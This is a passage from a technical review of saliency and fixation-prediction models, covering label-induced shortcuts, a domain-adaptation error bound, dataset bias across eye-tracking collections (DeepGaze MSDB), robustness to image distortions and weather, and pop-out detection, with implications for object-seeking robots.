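A model can pick up habits from what its labels leave out. The forest trains only on pixels that the depth program could label, so it gets no reliable examples of things that are neither flat surfaces nor objects of interest, such as curtains, coats on hooks or a wardrobe too large to qualify. A rule that marks everything except floor, wall and tabletop as salient would fit these labels almost perfectly.

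Such a rule may do little harm in an office with bare walls but could do a lot in a house with curtains in every room. The labels don't force the forest to learn this rule, as the unmarked trees show, but they contain little evidence against it.

The forest could also learn a location shortcut from the labels. The depth program rejects blobs at the edge of the image but labels floor and wall right up to it, so nearly all the labelled pixels there are "not salient". If the features reveal how close a pixel is to the edge, the forest could learn to give low scores there. It still recovered some objects cut off by the frame, so it can't have relied on this shortcut completely.

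Missing labels can also distort the probabilities in the first building. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pixels are salient, and the program labels half of the salient pixels and three quarters of the rest. The training data then contain 1,000 salient and 6,000 other pixels, so the share of salient pixels is 14% instead of 20%. With the same cue as before, the model learns a probability of 0.73 instead of the correct 0.80, which is still far too high for the tidy house.

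Craye and colleagues leave open whether a less accurate program that labelled more of each image would make a better teacher. It would probably make more mistakes on chairs and boxes, but it might also label the curtains that were missed.

### A bound on the loss

How badly can a model do in a new setting? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit for models that sort inputs into two classes, as a saliency model does when it cuts its scores at 0.5. They call the training setting the source and the new one the target. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, the bound is

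ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here h is the trained model, and H is the class of all models the learning method could have produced, such as every forest that uses a given set of features. The source error, ε_S(h), is the share of pixels that h gets wrong in the office, and the target error, ε_T(h), is the share it gets wrong in the house.

The distance d_HΔH measures how differently two models from the class can behave in the two settings:

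d_HΔH = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of models h and h′ in H (strictly, it is a supremum). One of them might recognise chairs while the other recognises ENSTA's walls. If they disagree on 2% of pixels in the office and 40% in the house, the distance is at least 0.76, and this term adds at least 0.38 to the bound. So the distance term covers shortcuts: it is large when two rules that look alike at home can come apart elsewhere.

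The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single model in H can achieve over both settings:

λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

The proof also uses h*, the model that achieves this minimum. In the house, h makes at most as many errors as h* does, plus the number of pixels on which the two models disagree. Their disagreement in the house exceeds their disagreement in the office by at most ½ d_HΔH. In the office, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

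A large λ means that no single model suits both settings. Suppose chairs take up 10% of the pixels in both the office and the house and look the same, but count as salient only in the office. Any model that sees only the image gets each chair pixel wrong in one building or the other, so λ is at least 0.10, and more office images can't change that. By definition, every model's errors in the two buildings add up to at least λ. If λ is 0.10 and extra training data cuts the office error from 0.04 to 0.01, the lowest possible error in the house rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

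The bound is much less useful for predicting how a particular robot will perform. Calculating λ requires labels from the house, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough of those, there would be no need to adapt a model from elsewhere. They left λ out when they applied their theory to product reviews because they expected that one model could recognise praise and complaints for any type of product.

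The distance can be estimated without labels, but it can easily be too large to be useful. One way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell the two settings apart. If the classifier gets 10% of the samples from each building wrong, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. This method underestimates d_HΔH, so the true bound is even higher. The bound then allows an error of more than 80% in the house, while a map that marks nothing is wrong about only 20% of the pixels in a building where 20% are salient. The estimate can also reflect differences that may not affect the saliency model, such as the carpet, which often lets a classifier tell an office from a house.

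Likewise, when models were trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on reviews of clothing, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of guessing. The distance was still useful for comparison, since errors were higher when the types of product were further apart. Applying the theory with values close to those of their review data, Ben-David and colleagues also calculate that a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the target should ignore the source data, however much there is.

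### Are weak features to blame instead?

Some models may fail in a new setting because they have poor features, not because they specialised in their training setting. In the ENSTA team's test on images from a house, the random forest with simple colour features failed, while the one with deep features did well. If training in a few rooms were enough to ruin a model, both should have failed.

This is good evidence that features matter, and a test image from the ENSTA building supports it. The image shows a chessboard whose pieces are the same colours as its squares. The forest with simple features did clearly worse on it than the one with deep features. Both had trained in that building, so a change of setting can't explain the failure.

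Still, the simple features had done well overall in familiar rooms, so they were strong enough for a rule that works there but too weak for one that also works elsewhere. Weak features and specialisation together explain this forest's failure, because the features limited which rules it could learn, and training in those rooms led it to learn one that didn't work in other environments.

A richer class of models can reduce λ if weak features make it large, but not if identical images need different scores in the two settings. A richer class can also increase the bound's distance term, because it contains more pairs of models whose scores might diverge in the new setting.

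To find the cause in practice, one could keep the features fixed and train three forests: one in the office, one in the house and one in both. If the office-trained forest does badly in the house, the other two show why:

| House-trained forest, tested in the house | Jointly trained forest, tested in both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | The features are too weak for the house |
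| Good | Good | The features suffice, but office training selected a local rule |
| Good | Bad | The settings need different rules, or the features can't express a shared one |

In the last case, repeating the experiment with stronger features would help decide between the two explanations. One could also test for shortcuts directly by replacing an object in the image, such as a chair, with background. If the map still marks the spot where the object stood, the model is relying on the surroundings. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) takes a related approach with trained vision models, intervening on image regions associated with shortcuts and checking whether performance changes.

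Kümmerer and colleagues trained fixation models equivalent to the house and joint models, neither of which the ENSTA team trained. Their models did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the features were good enough. The joint model without dataset-specific settings did worse, which corresponds to the last row of the table. It matched the separately trained models when given fewer than twenty adjustable numbers per dataset, with everything else shared. They also repeated their main experiments with several other feature networks, including older ones, and performance dropped on unfamiliar datasets with all of them.

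Weak features are therefore a poor explanation for most of the loss in that study. Different groups of observers viewed the photographs under different conditions, and a model can't infer those differences from the image unless it finds a shortcut. Better features could well help more for robots that look for objects, because the geometric definition of an object stays the same from one building to the next.

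## How much accuracy is lost between collections of photographs, and what explains the loss?

Collections of photographs make it possible to measure the loss. The ENSTA team's test in a house couldn't do this, because nobody had trained a second model in that house for comparison. Several research groups have each recorded eye movements over a thousand or more pictures, enough to train a model on each collection and test it on the others. Kümmerer and colleagues did this with five collections in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025).

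Saliency models lost more than 40% of their information gain when they were trained on one collection and tested on another, even though most of the pictures were ordinary photographs and people viewed them on a screen with little or no task. Training on more collections recovered less than half of the loss. Adjusting fewer than twenty parameters for the new collection recovered most of the rest.

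### The five collections

*Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) gives the number of viewers for most of the collections. MIT1003 has 1,003 photographs and 15 viewers. The public part of CAT2000 has 2,000 images and 18 viewers, and its 20 categories range from indoor scenes to cartoons and fractals. COCO-Freeview shows everyday scenes and has 10 viewers per image. DAEMONS, from the University of Potsdam, has 2,400 images and 250 participants, according to the *DAEMONS* page in the documentation of pymovements, an eye-tracking software library.

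The fifth collection, FIGRIM, comes from a memory experiment in which people had to spot pictures they had already seen. Kümmerer and colleagues used only the data from each person's first viewing of a picture. They argue that this is close to free viewing, because researchers running free-viewing experiments often tell people to expect a memory test to keep them engaged.

In CAT2000, the team also found gaze traces from one participant that all clustered in the same small area far from the middle of the image. They took this for a tracking fault and removed those traces. A model trained on them might have learned that people tend to look at that spot.

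### Training setups and baseline

Every model in the main experiments first learned from SALICON's mouse movements. The team then trained models in four ways:

1. on one collection, testing the model on the other four;
2. on four collections, testing it on the fifth, with the same settings for all;
3. on four collections, with a few settings that could differ between collections, and with either averaged or newly fitted settings for the fifth;
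4. on all five collections, testing it on pictures held out from each.

The score of the fourth kind of model is the reference for what is achievable. The inter-dataset gap is the difference between that score and the score of a model trained on one other collection. The generalization gap is the part of that difference that remains when the model is trained on four other collections instead of one.

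The score is information gain over the center bias of the collection under test.

### The size of the loss

The paper gives exact averages for three of the setups and percentages that determine the fourth:

| Training | Information gain (bits per fixation) | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| One other collection | about 0.58 | 56% |
| Four other collections, no adaptation | 0.772 | 75% |
| Four other collections, then adaptation | 0.972 | 94% |
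| All five collections | 1.034 | 100% |

The generalization gap is 0.262 bits, the difference between the full score of 1.034 bits and the score of 0.772 bits before adaptation. Kümmerer and colleagues report that this is 58% of the inter-dataset gap, so the inter-dataset gap must be about 0.45 bits, or 44% of the full score. Adaptation raises the score to 0.972 bits, which recovers 76% of the generalization gap.

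Converted from bits to probabilities, these scores mean that the fully trained model gives the places where people looked about 2.05 times the probability that the center bias does (as a geometric mean). After training on one other collection, the factor is about 1.5. A model trained this way still predicts much better than center bias alone, so it has learned something general about where people look.

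The loss looks small when measured by AUC. When the model trained on four collections is tested on the fifth without adaptation, its information gain is a quarter lower than with full training, but its AUC drops from 0.891 to 0.876. This is partly because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

More varied training data helps by about 0.19 bits. But four collections contain four sets of viewing habits, and the training data doesn't indicate which set, if any, applies to a fifth. Averaging the predictions of models trained on single collections did about as well as training a single model on several, and far worse than adaptation.

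### How the model separates pictures from viewing conditions

The new model, later named DeepGaze MSDB (for "multi-scale dataset bias"), has a large part that all collections share and a small part that differs between them. It works in five steps:

1. It resizes the image to ten different resolutions.
2. Two existing networks, CLIP and DINOv2, process each version. CLIP is good at capturing the overall scene, and DINOv2 at precise local detail. Together they produce 2,560 feature maps.
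3. The model takes a weighted average of these maps over the ten resolutions.
4. A small "readout" network with 26,460 adjustable parameters turns the average into one map, S, of how strongly each location attracts the gaze.
5. The model rescales and blurs this map, adds the center bias, and converts the result into probabilities.

The last step follows the formula

P(x | I) = softmax[ blur_σ(k · S) + β log p_cb(x) ],

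where p_cb is the center bias. The softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. All collections share the readout network, which learns what attracts the gaze. The weights in step 3 and the quantities k, σ, β and p_cb can differ from one collection to the next.

Ten size weights set how much each resolution counts. Kümmerer and colleagues chose five resolutions relative to the picture, with the longer side between 128 and 1,024 pixels. The other five are absolute, with between 5 and 30 pixels per degree of visual angle, a measure of how large something appears to the eye. Objects that fill the same share of a picture can differ in visual angle. According to the dataset list of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, one degree covers about 35 pixels in the MIT300 photographs, which are 1,024 pixels long, and about 38 pixels in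 CAT2000's images, which are 1,920 pixels wide. The MIT300 photographs therefore span about 29 degrees and the CAT2000 images about 50. A dog that fills a tenth of the picture's width would take up about 3 degrees of a viewer's visual field in MIT300 and 5 in CAT2000.

The **priority scaling** parameter, k, sets how strongly people favour the most attractive places. If S is one unit higher at a face than at a house, then, ignoring blur and center bias, the face is 2.2 times as likely to attract a fixation with k = 0.8, 2.7 times with k = 1 and 3.3 times with k = 1.2. The best value clearly depends on how long the viewers saw each picture. But in an earlier conference poster, *Generalizing fixation predictions within and across datasets*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2024) found that viewing time explains only part of the difference between collections. They suspect that viewers' engagement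 matters too.

The **blur** σ sets how widely fixations scatter around whatever attracts them. Its learned values range from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 degrees, and the value for DAEMONS is much smaller than the others.

The center-bias map p_cb records where people look regardless of the picture, and has two to five parameters, depending on the method. Photographers tend to put interesting things in the middle, so the readout network already predicts some of the center bias from the content. The weight β prevents this part from being counted twice. The learned weights are roughly between 0.5 and 0.7. If the center-bias map makes a central pixel ten times as likely to be looked at as one near the edge, a weight of 0.6 reduces that factor to about four.

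That makes 15 to 18 parameters in all. The phrase "fewer than 20 parameters" somewhat understates how much information the model takes from the new data, because with a full dataset the center bias is a smoothed map of all the fixations in the new collection, and its two parameters only control the smoothing. For a robot builder, the amount of data needed is a better guide to the effort of adapting the model than the parameter count.

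A difference in center bias between collections is a prior shift. Differences in priority scaling and blur are closer to concept shift, because the same pixels should get different fixation probabilities if people look at the photograph for five seconds instead of two.

### Which differences matter most

To measure how much each difference contributes, the team started with averaged settings and fitted one kind of setting after another to the new collection. On average, center bias and size weights contributed equally and accounted for much of the improvement. Priority scaling added a little more. The center-bias weight and the blur barely changed the average, though the center-bias weight helped on MIT1003 and CAT2000, and the blur helped on DAEMONS and FIGRIM.

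These contributions depend on the order in which the team added the factors. Center bias came first, so any benefit it shares with its own weight counts towards center bias. The error bars are also large because the collections differ so much. The exact ranking is therefore unreliable, but center bias and size clearly matter more than the rest.

In a supplementary experiment that isolates the effect of the settings more cleanly, Kümmerer and colleagues deliberately gave the model trained on all five collections the wrong settings. The model scored 1.26 bits on DAEMONS with the DAEMONS settings but only 0.46 with those for FIGRIM, although nothing else had changed and its shared network had learned from both collections. The same network can therefore lose almost two thirds of its score when its settings reflect the wrong assumptions about how people were looking.

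Using another collection's settings sometimes lowered accuracy only slightly. With COCO-Freeview's settings, the model scored 1.20 on MIT1003 instead of 1.24. Averaged settings were usually among the best alternatives to a collection's own, so they are a sensible default for an unknown collection.

### One collection supplies half the gap

The averages hide large differences. In the table below, all scores are in bits per fixation, and the first three columns of scores come from models trained on the four other collections. The model in the "shared settings" column used one set of settings for all its training data. The model in the next column learned separate settings and used their average. The last column shows how much adaptation improved on shared settings.

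| Tested on | Shared settings | Averaged settings | Adapted | Trained on all five | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT1003 | 1.123 | 1.172 | 1.217 | 1.240 | 80% |
| CAT2000 | 0.259 | 0.249 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 80% |
| COCO-Freeview | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.965 | 1.031 | 51% |
| DAEMONS | 0.625 | 0.538 | 1.149 | 1.258 | 83% |
| FIGRIM | 0.954 | 0.883 | 1.059 | 1.117 | 64% |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.746 | 0.972 | 1.034 | 76% |

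With shared settings, the model loses 9% of its score on MIT1003, 13% on COCO-Freeview and 15% on FIGRIM, but half on CAT2000 and DAEMONS. The loss on DAEMONS is 0.633 bits, which is 48% of the total over all five collections. Without DAEMONS, the average loss would be 17% instead of 25%, and adaptation would close 70% of the gap instead of 76%.

A model that moves to a new collection might lose a tenth of its score or half of it, and the average loss over five collections is a poor guide to the loss on a sixth. The percentage lost also depends on how much there is to predict. In bits, the loss on CAT2000 is less than half the loss on DAEMONS, but the two are the same in percent because even full training gains only 0.522 bits on CAT2000.

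Center bias helps to explain both cases. On CAT2000, it alone beats a uniform prediction by around 1.4 bits per fixation, which leaves little for the content of the image to explain. On DAEMONS it gains only about 0.3 bits, so people's gaze must have been spread much more evenly over the pictures. A model that uses the center bias from the other collections will predict far too many fixations in the middle for DAEMONS. DAEMONS also needs a smaller blur and more weight on high resolutions, so averaged settings are wrong for it in several ways. The model scored 0.538 with those settings and 1.149 after adaptation.

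### How many images adaptation needs

Full adaptation used every available training image, from 902 for MIT1003 to 3,714 for COCO-Freeview. The team then repeated the adaptation with small random samples, starting with three images, and tested each adapted model on all the held-out images. Five to ten images were enough to beat averaged settings. With about 50, the model performed nearly as well as it did with full adaptation on all five collections.

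The center bias is hard to estimate from a few images, because a map made only from the fixations on them mostly shows where the objects in those images happened to be. A simple blob in the middle works better with small samples but misses real structure once there is more data. Kümmerer and colleagues therefore combined the two with a uniform component and fitted the proportions to the data.

Each image counts once here, however many people viewed it. With 10 viewers and five seconds per image, as in COCO-Freeview's test set, 50 images take each viewer just over four minutes. The session is short, but it still requires an eye tracker and ten people in the new setting. The team suggests that one could sometimes set the numbers without new recordings, since each has a clear meaning. Someone who knows the viewing distance and viewing time could make an informed guess. The paper doesn't test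 this, and the 2024 result on viewing time suggests that such guesses would be only partly right.

### When transfer fails completely, and when it hardly costs anything

The supplement reports a much worse failure on SALICON than on DAEMONS. The team trained a new version of the model without SALICON data and then tested it on that dataset. With averaged settings it scored −0.03 bits, slightly worse than ignoring the picture and predicting SALICON's own center bias. Adapting the few settings raised the score to 0.26, which closed 85% of the gap to the 0.31 reached by a model trained on SALICON.

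The likely reason is that SALICON contains crowd workers' mouse movements, whereas the other collections contain eye movements recorded in a laboratory. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which fine-tunes a vision model on SALICON to make its attention more humanlike, also warns that mouse data adds noise and may add spatial bias.

By contrast, the model trained on all five collections showed little measurable loss on two small ones. Toronto has 120 images, and Kienzle has 200 random crops from greyscale photographs of natural scenes. With averaged settings, the model scored 1.080 bits on Toronto and 1.499 on Kienzle, and adaptation raised both scores by only about 0.01. Its predecessor, DeepGaze IIE, scored 1.004 and 0.662. Greyscale crops look less like the training data than most photographs do, so an unusual appearance alone doesn't have to hurt a model with good features. However,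 both collections were too small to train a reference model on, so nobody could measure whether a gap remained after adaptation.

### Why an older model came out ahead

Averaged over the five collections, DeepGaze IIE scores 0.831 bits, and the new model scores 0.772 with shared settings and 0.746 with averaged ones. The older model scores higher even though it had trained on only one of the five collections, MIT1003, while the new one had trained on four every time.

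DeepGaze IIE's lead comes entirely from DAEMONS, where it scores 1.006. On the other four collections it averages 0.788, compared with 0.808 and 0.798 for the two versions of the new model. DeepGaze IIE had an advantage in that comparison because it had trained on MIT1003, while the new model had not when it was tested there.

DeepGaze IIE had another advantage, because the team ran each older model at the resolution that gave it the best score on each collection. This is a small adaptation, and it concerns image size, one of the two differences that matter most. It could easily have helped on DAEMONS, which needs high resolutions, but the paper doesn't report scores at a fixed resolution. DeepGaze IIE also averages several networks to avoid overconfident predictions, which may protect it from information gain's heavy penalties.

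Training on more collections does not automatically make a model more robust. A model trained on four collections did worse on DAEMONS than a model with a suitable resolution trained on only one. But training data does matter, since retraining DeepGaze IIE on all five collections by itself produced about half of the difference between the old model and the fully trained new one.

### Results on the hidden test sets

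One might worry that the authors tuned their model on the same pictures they used to test it. An outside check comes from Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, in *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, a public ranking that keeps the fixations for its test pictures secret. It isn't fully independent, since Kümmerer and Bethge help to run it. The benchmark started in 2019 as the successor to an older one at MIT, and scores models on three test sets: MIT300, a further 2,000 images from CAT2000, and 1,000 from COCO-Freeview. (Its site gives the viewing time for MIT300 as three seconds, whereas Bylinskii and colleagues reported two.)

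In bits per fixation, the results are:

| | MIT300 | CAT2000 | COCO-Freeview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze IIE | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| New model, averaged settings | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| New model, adapted | 1.24 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| New model, trained on all five | 1.25 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Agreement between viewers, 2025 estimate | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between viewers, 2026 estimate | 1.45 | 0.59 | 1.14 |

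These results follow the same pattern as the main experiments. Without adaptation, the new model loses 4% of its full score on MIT300 and 12% on COCO-Freeview, but 59% on CAT2000. It also beats DeepGaze IIE on all three datasets, which suggests that the older model's lead elsewhere was an exception.

CAT2000 has long been hard for models from other settings. On the public leaderboard, the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000*, 21 of the 29 listed models have a lower AUC than the plain center bias, including deep networks such as SalGAN and EML-NET. *Deep Gaze I* has a slightly higher AUC than the center bias but an information gain of −0.15. On the public part of CAT2000, even some hand-designed models that predate deep learning beat EML-NET. Some of these failures only mean that a map lacks a center bias, which greatly lowers AUC on this collection. In March 2026, DeepGaze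 IIE still led the leaderboard, which had no entry for the new model.

The 2025 estimates of agreement between viewers measure how well the other viewers' fixations predict one person's. They are supposed to be a ceiling on a model's accuracy, but the new model exceeds them on CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the estimates were too low because they blurred everyone's fixations by the same amount everywhere. Their method blurs less where fixations cluster, fits its settings to each image, and mixes in predictions from DeepGaze MSDB. The model reaches between 87% and 94% of the ceiling estimated this way.

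The ceiling is somewhat circular because it includes the model it is used to evaluate. The paper argues that this is justified because the model adds knowledge from other images and is never given the fixation under test. That is reasonable, but the mixture can always give the model more weight when it predicts well, so the model could hardly ever exceed the ceiling by much. The circularity doesn't affect the gap figures, because they compare models with one another on the recorded fixations, and a higher ceiling leaves every model's information gain unchanged.

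*Raising the Ceiling* shares an author with the 2025 study and uses its model, so it isn't an independent replication. No other group seems to have repeated the five-collection experiment.

### Limits of the study

Kümmerer and colleagues mostly used natural images for their model, DeepGaze MSDB, and say future work should include other kinds. Of the six images on which Agrawal and colleagues found the model's largest errors, two are paintings. *AVAtt* (2026) tested several older models on a new collection of paintings without retraining them. The best, UNISAL, produced maps that had a correlation of 0.695 with the viewers' fixation maps, compared with 0.807 between fixation maps from one half of the viewers and those from the other half. The test didn't include DeepGaze MSDB, so it remains unclear whether adapting that model's few settings would be enough for art.

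All five collections also involve free viewing, or something close to it. Viewers weren't searching for an object or choosing where to step. The standard benchmarks don't provide the missing data. *TDSal* (2026) presents a model that predicts where people look during four kinds of task, but its transfer to SALICON or MIT300 couldn't be tested because neither has recordings for those tasks.

The third limit concerns what people find interesting. The bias settings can change how strongly everyone favours faces over houses, but they can't make one group prefer text while another prefers faces, which would require changing the shared readout network. The paper suggests that such semantic differences exist, because the model trained on all five collections did no better on average than models trained on each one separately, with both scoring 1.034. The extra data did help with the hardest images,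 but something seems to have cancelled out the benefit on the others. Semantic differences may also account for some of the 0.062 bits that adaptation failed to recover.

### How far the figures apply to robots

The researchers think most of their bias settings depend more on how an experiment was run than on its pictures, with the size weights as a possible exception. Several of these experimental conditions have no equivalent for a robot that looks for objects. The ENSTA depth program gives a chair the same label however long the chair stays in view. Its labels also don't scatter around the chair the way fixations do, so a blur setting would have nothing to correct.

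Center bias and object size, the two most important differences between the photograph collections, have equivalents in robots, because a camera's height affects where objects lie in the frame and its lens affects how large they look. A robot builder could correct for both by measuring the new camera. But a robot in a new building also encounters furniture, floors and lighting that its model wasn't trained on. The photograph study is much less informative about that problem, because its collections overlap heavily in what they show.

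A robot could therefore lose much less than 40% in a new building if the camera stays the same and the features are good, or much more if the new rooms look very different. The figure of 50 images doesn't carry over either, because it applies to a model whose shared network already works in the new setting and needs only a few corrections. In the house, the ENSTA forest with simple colour features would have needed to learn new rules for telling objects from background, and adjusting center bias or image size could not have provided them.

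## What happens when image quality, scene type or observers change?

The five photograph collections differ mainly in how people viewed the pictures, and most of the pictures are sharp and upright. A camera on a moving robot also produces blurred, dark and tilted images. If a fixation model scores worse on such an image, the model may no longer detect what attracts people's gaze, or people may be looking at different places than they would in the original. Researchers have to record eye movements on both the original and the altered image to tell which.

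### Nineteen versions of a hundred pictures

In *Invariance Analysis of Saliency Models versus Human Gaze During Scene Free Viewing*, Che, Borji and colleagues (2018) made 18 altered versions of each of 100 pictures from CAT2000. The pictures were 55 indoor and outdoor scenes and 15 each of cartoons, artworks and fractals. Some versions had motion blur, noise, heavy compression or low contrast. Others were rotated, cropped, mirrored, reduced to line drawings, or sheared (slanted so that rectangles become parallelograms).

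Forty people viewed the images for four seconds each. The team divided the viewers into four groups and showed each group only four or five of the 19 versions, to limit the effect of remembering a picture. Ten people viewed each image.

The viewers agreed less about where to look in some versions than in others. The table shows how well their fixations predicted one another, measured by shuffled AUC and normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). NSS is the average value of a map at the fixated points, after the map is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

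| Version | Shuffled AUC | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 3.44 |
| Mirrored | 0.73 | 3.36 |
| Very low contrast | 0.70 | 3.43 |
| Strong noise | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| Upside down | 0.69 | 3.06 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.65 | 2.59 |
| Sheared in both directions | 0.66 | 2.12 |
| Rotated by 135 degrees | 0.65 | 2.10 |

The team then ran 21 saliency models, 15 with hand-designed features and six deep networks, on all 1,900 images. The models did worst on the 135-degree rotation and on shearing in both directions. The deep networks scored better on average, but some failed badly on particular distortions, while several hand-designed models were more consistent. The choice of model affected scores more than the type of distortion did.

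### How much of the drop is the models' fault?

For four of the deep networks, Che and colleagues give scores on two groups of images. The first group contains the originals and six alterations that hardly changed people's gaze, such as mirroring and moderate noise. The second contains seven that changed it a lot, including rotation, cropping and strong motion blur. The table compares two of these networks with the agreement between viewers, averaged over the versions in each group. (One of the networks has the same name as the SALICON dataset.)

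| NSS | Gaze hardly changed | Gaze changed a lot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between viewers | 3.12 | 2.42 | 22% |
| ML-Net | 1.94 | 1.48 | 24% |
| SALICON network | 1.60 | 1.12 | 30% |

The other two networks, both versions of a model called SAM, seem to lose only 10% and 15%. But the paper lists the same three scores for both networks on the second group, to four decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

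By this measure, the networks' scores fell only slightly more than the viewers' did, so most of the networks' drop could reflect viewers looking less consistently. On shuffled AUC, however, the viewers' margin over chance shrank by 18%, while the margins of ML-Net and the SALICON network each shrank by about 40%.

When an image is altered, people may also agree on a different place to look. In one street scene, a guide board attracted more attention than the pedestrians, but shearing the picture reversed this. For a model that scores a sign the same way at any angle, this change works like a concept shift.

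Most models' saliency maps of distorted pictures matched where people looked in the originals better than where they looked in the distorted versions. This suggests that the models kept predicting gaze as if the pictures were undistorted, although gaze on the originals was also more consistent and therefore easier to predict.

Noise is different because people coped with it well. *How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2019), which uses the same design and adds a 22nd model, lists strong noise, very low contrast, rotation and shearing as the four hardest alterations for the models. Changes in where people looked can't explain some of the SALICON network's errors. In one noisy picture, it missed a face and marked a hand instead. On many other noisy pictures it marked the left and right sides, and at very low contrast it marked the whole image.

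### Which altered images are safe to train on?

Programmers often enlarge a training set by rotating, cropping or mirroring its images and reusing the labels, a practice called data augmentation. A classifier can usually learn from the result because a rotated dog is still a dog. A fixation model needs a transformation T that moves people's gaze along with the picture:

p(Tx | TI) ≈ p(x | I).

Here, I is the original image, TI is the altered one, and Tx is where the transformation moves location x. A transformation is label-preserving if it satisfies this condition and label-changing if it doesn't. Reusing the original fixations after a label-changing transformation trains the model on incorrect labels.

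Che and colleagues classify mirroring, turning upside down, moderate noise, compression, a moderate loss of contrast and slight shearing as label-preserving. They classify rotation, cropping, stronger shearing and strong motion blur as label-changing. Cropping is label-changing because it can remove whatever people were looking at. When the team cropped the station board out of a picture of a railway station, viewers looked at the advertisements and the train instead.

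To test these categories, the team fine-tuned the four networks on different sets of images. After training on label-preserving versions, the SALICON network scored an NSS of 1.71 on such images, compared with 1.62 after training on unaltered CAT2000 pictures. Training on label-changing versions lowered all four networks' scores by between 0.5% and 5% compared with training on unaltered pictures, even though the test images had undergone the same transformations. Training on rotated pictures should have helped if the labels had been right.

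These effects are small compared with the benefit of training on CAT2000. That training alone raised the NSS of one version of SAM from 1.67 to 2.29 on the first group of images, and the label-preserving versions raised it only slightly further, to 2.36. In the 2019 study, expanding a set of 1,500 unaltered CAT2000 pictures to 10,500 with label-preserving transformations also improved predictions on ordinary pictures.

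Many more transformations are safe for a robot that looks for objects. A chair's pixels still belong to a chair after rotation or cropping, so programmers can use both. But if the model does badly on tilted images, the robot's builder can't attribute the errors to a change in the correct answer.

### Weather and noise in newer tests

Weather benchmarks also depend on labels staying correct after the image changes. In *WXSOD*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 14,945 images for salient object detection, the task of outlining the objects that stand out most. They used software to add rain, snow, fog, darkness or overexposure to outdoor photographs that already had outlines, and kept those outlines. This works as long as the most striking object is still visible. If fog hides a boat, people will probably pick out something else, and a model that does the same will lose points.

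The team's 554 photographs of real bad weather avoid this problem. Seven annotators looked at these images directly, and an object counted as salient if at least half of them chose it. Chen and colleagues compared 17 existing methods with their own network, which also learns to recognise the type of weather. Their network ranked first on both the artificial and the real images. This suggests that knowing the weather helps, but a ranking on bad-weather images doesn't show how much accuracy each method lost compared with clear weather.

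*Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) divides the WXSOD training images into nine subsets by weather, so that researchers can train a model on one type at a time. The subsets range from 631 clear images to 1,562 with both rain and fog.

*COD10K-C* (2026) does measure the loss, for models that find camouflaged objects. It applies artificial damage at five levels of severity and scores the results with Dice, which is another name for F1. Fog cost the models only about 3% of their score. Rain and noise did more harm:

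| Model | Undamaged images | Rain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.632 | 0.566 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.566 |

RobustCODLite, the benchmark's own model, is less accurate than SINet-v2 on undamaged images, but rain barely lowers its score, and it is more accurate than SINet-v2 on rainy images. The two are equally accurate on noisy images. Noise cut the score of a third model, ZoomNet, by 25%. So a robot builder can't choose a model only by its score on undamaged images, or only by how little its score drops on damaged ones.

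According to *COD10K-C*, fog has a small effect because changes in brightness and contrast leave the shapes in an image intact. Che and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2018, compressing their images into a fifth of the normal brightness range, which may be why their finding on low contrast seems to contradict this explanation.

Noise was therefore still a serious problem in 2026, at least for these models. A camouflaged object differs from its background only in fine detail, which noise easily destroys, so models that detect a chair on a bare floor may lose less accuracy. None of these newer benchmarks tests fixation models, so they don't show whether a recent one such as DeepGaze MSDB would still make the SALICON network's errors. Noise is probably the most relevant kind of image damage for robots, because cameras produce more of it in dim rooms.

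### One item unlike the rest

People immediately notice a red bar among green ones. Early hand-designed models used contrast rules built for such cases. Deep networks predict gaze on photographs much better than those models, but they often miss the bar.

*Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) compares five models on 80 artificial displays in which one item differs from the rest in colour, orientation, curvature or another feature. Each model's score is the average of its normalised saliency map inside the odd item's outline. The two hand-designed models, BMS and GBVS, scored 3.65 and 2.57. The deep networks DeepGaze II, SAM and DVA scored 1.66, 1.25 and 1.19.

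The study also measured how strongly the odd item stood out in the layers of VGG-16, an object-recognition network that many saliency models build on. The score was 2.12 in a middle layer but only 0.38 in the last, so the signal was present and then lost. Retraining on the SALICON photographs never raised the last layer's score above 0.98, but it raised the response to people's heads from 1.21 to as much as 3.38. Marking heads helps a network predict fixations in photographs, which contain many heads but rarely a single odd bar, so training does little to preserve the odd-item signal.

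To find the odd item in a display, a network has to compare the items with one another, which a score learned for each kind of object doesn't do. A network that had learned only that red is salient would find a red bar among green ones, but if the colours were swapped, it would mark every bar except the right one.

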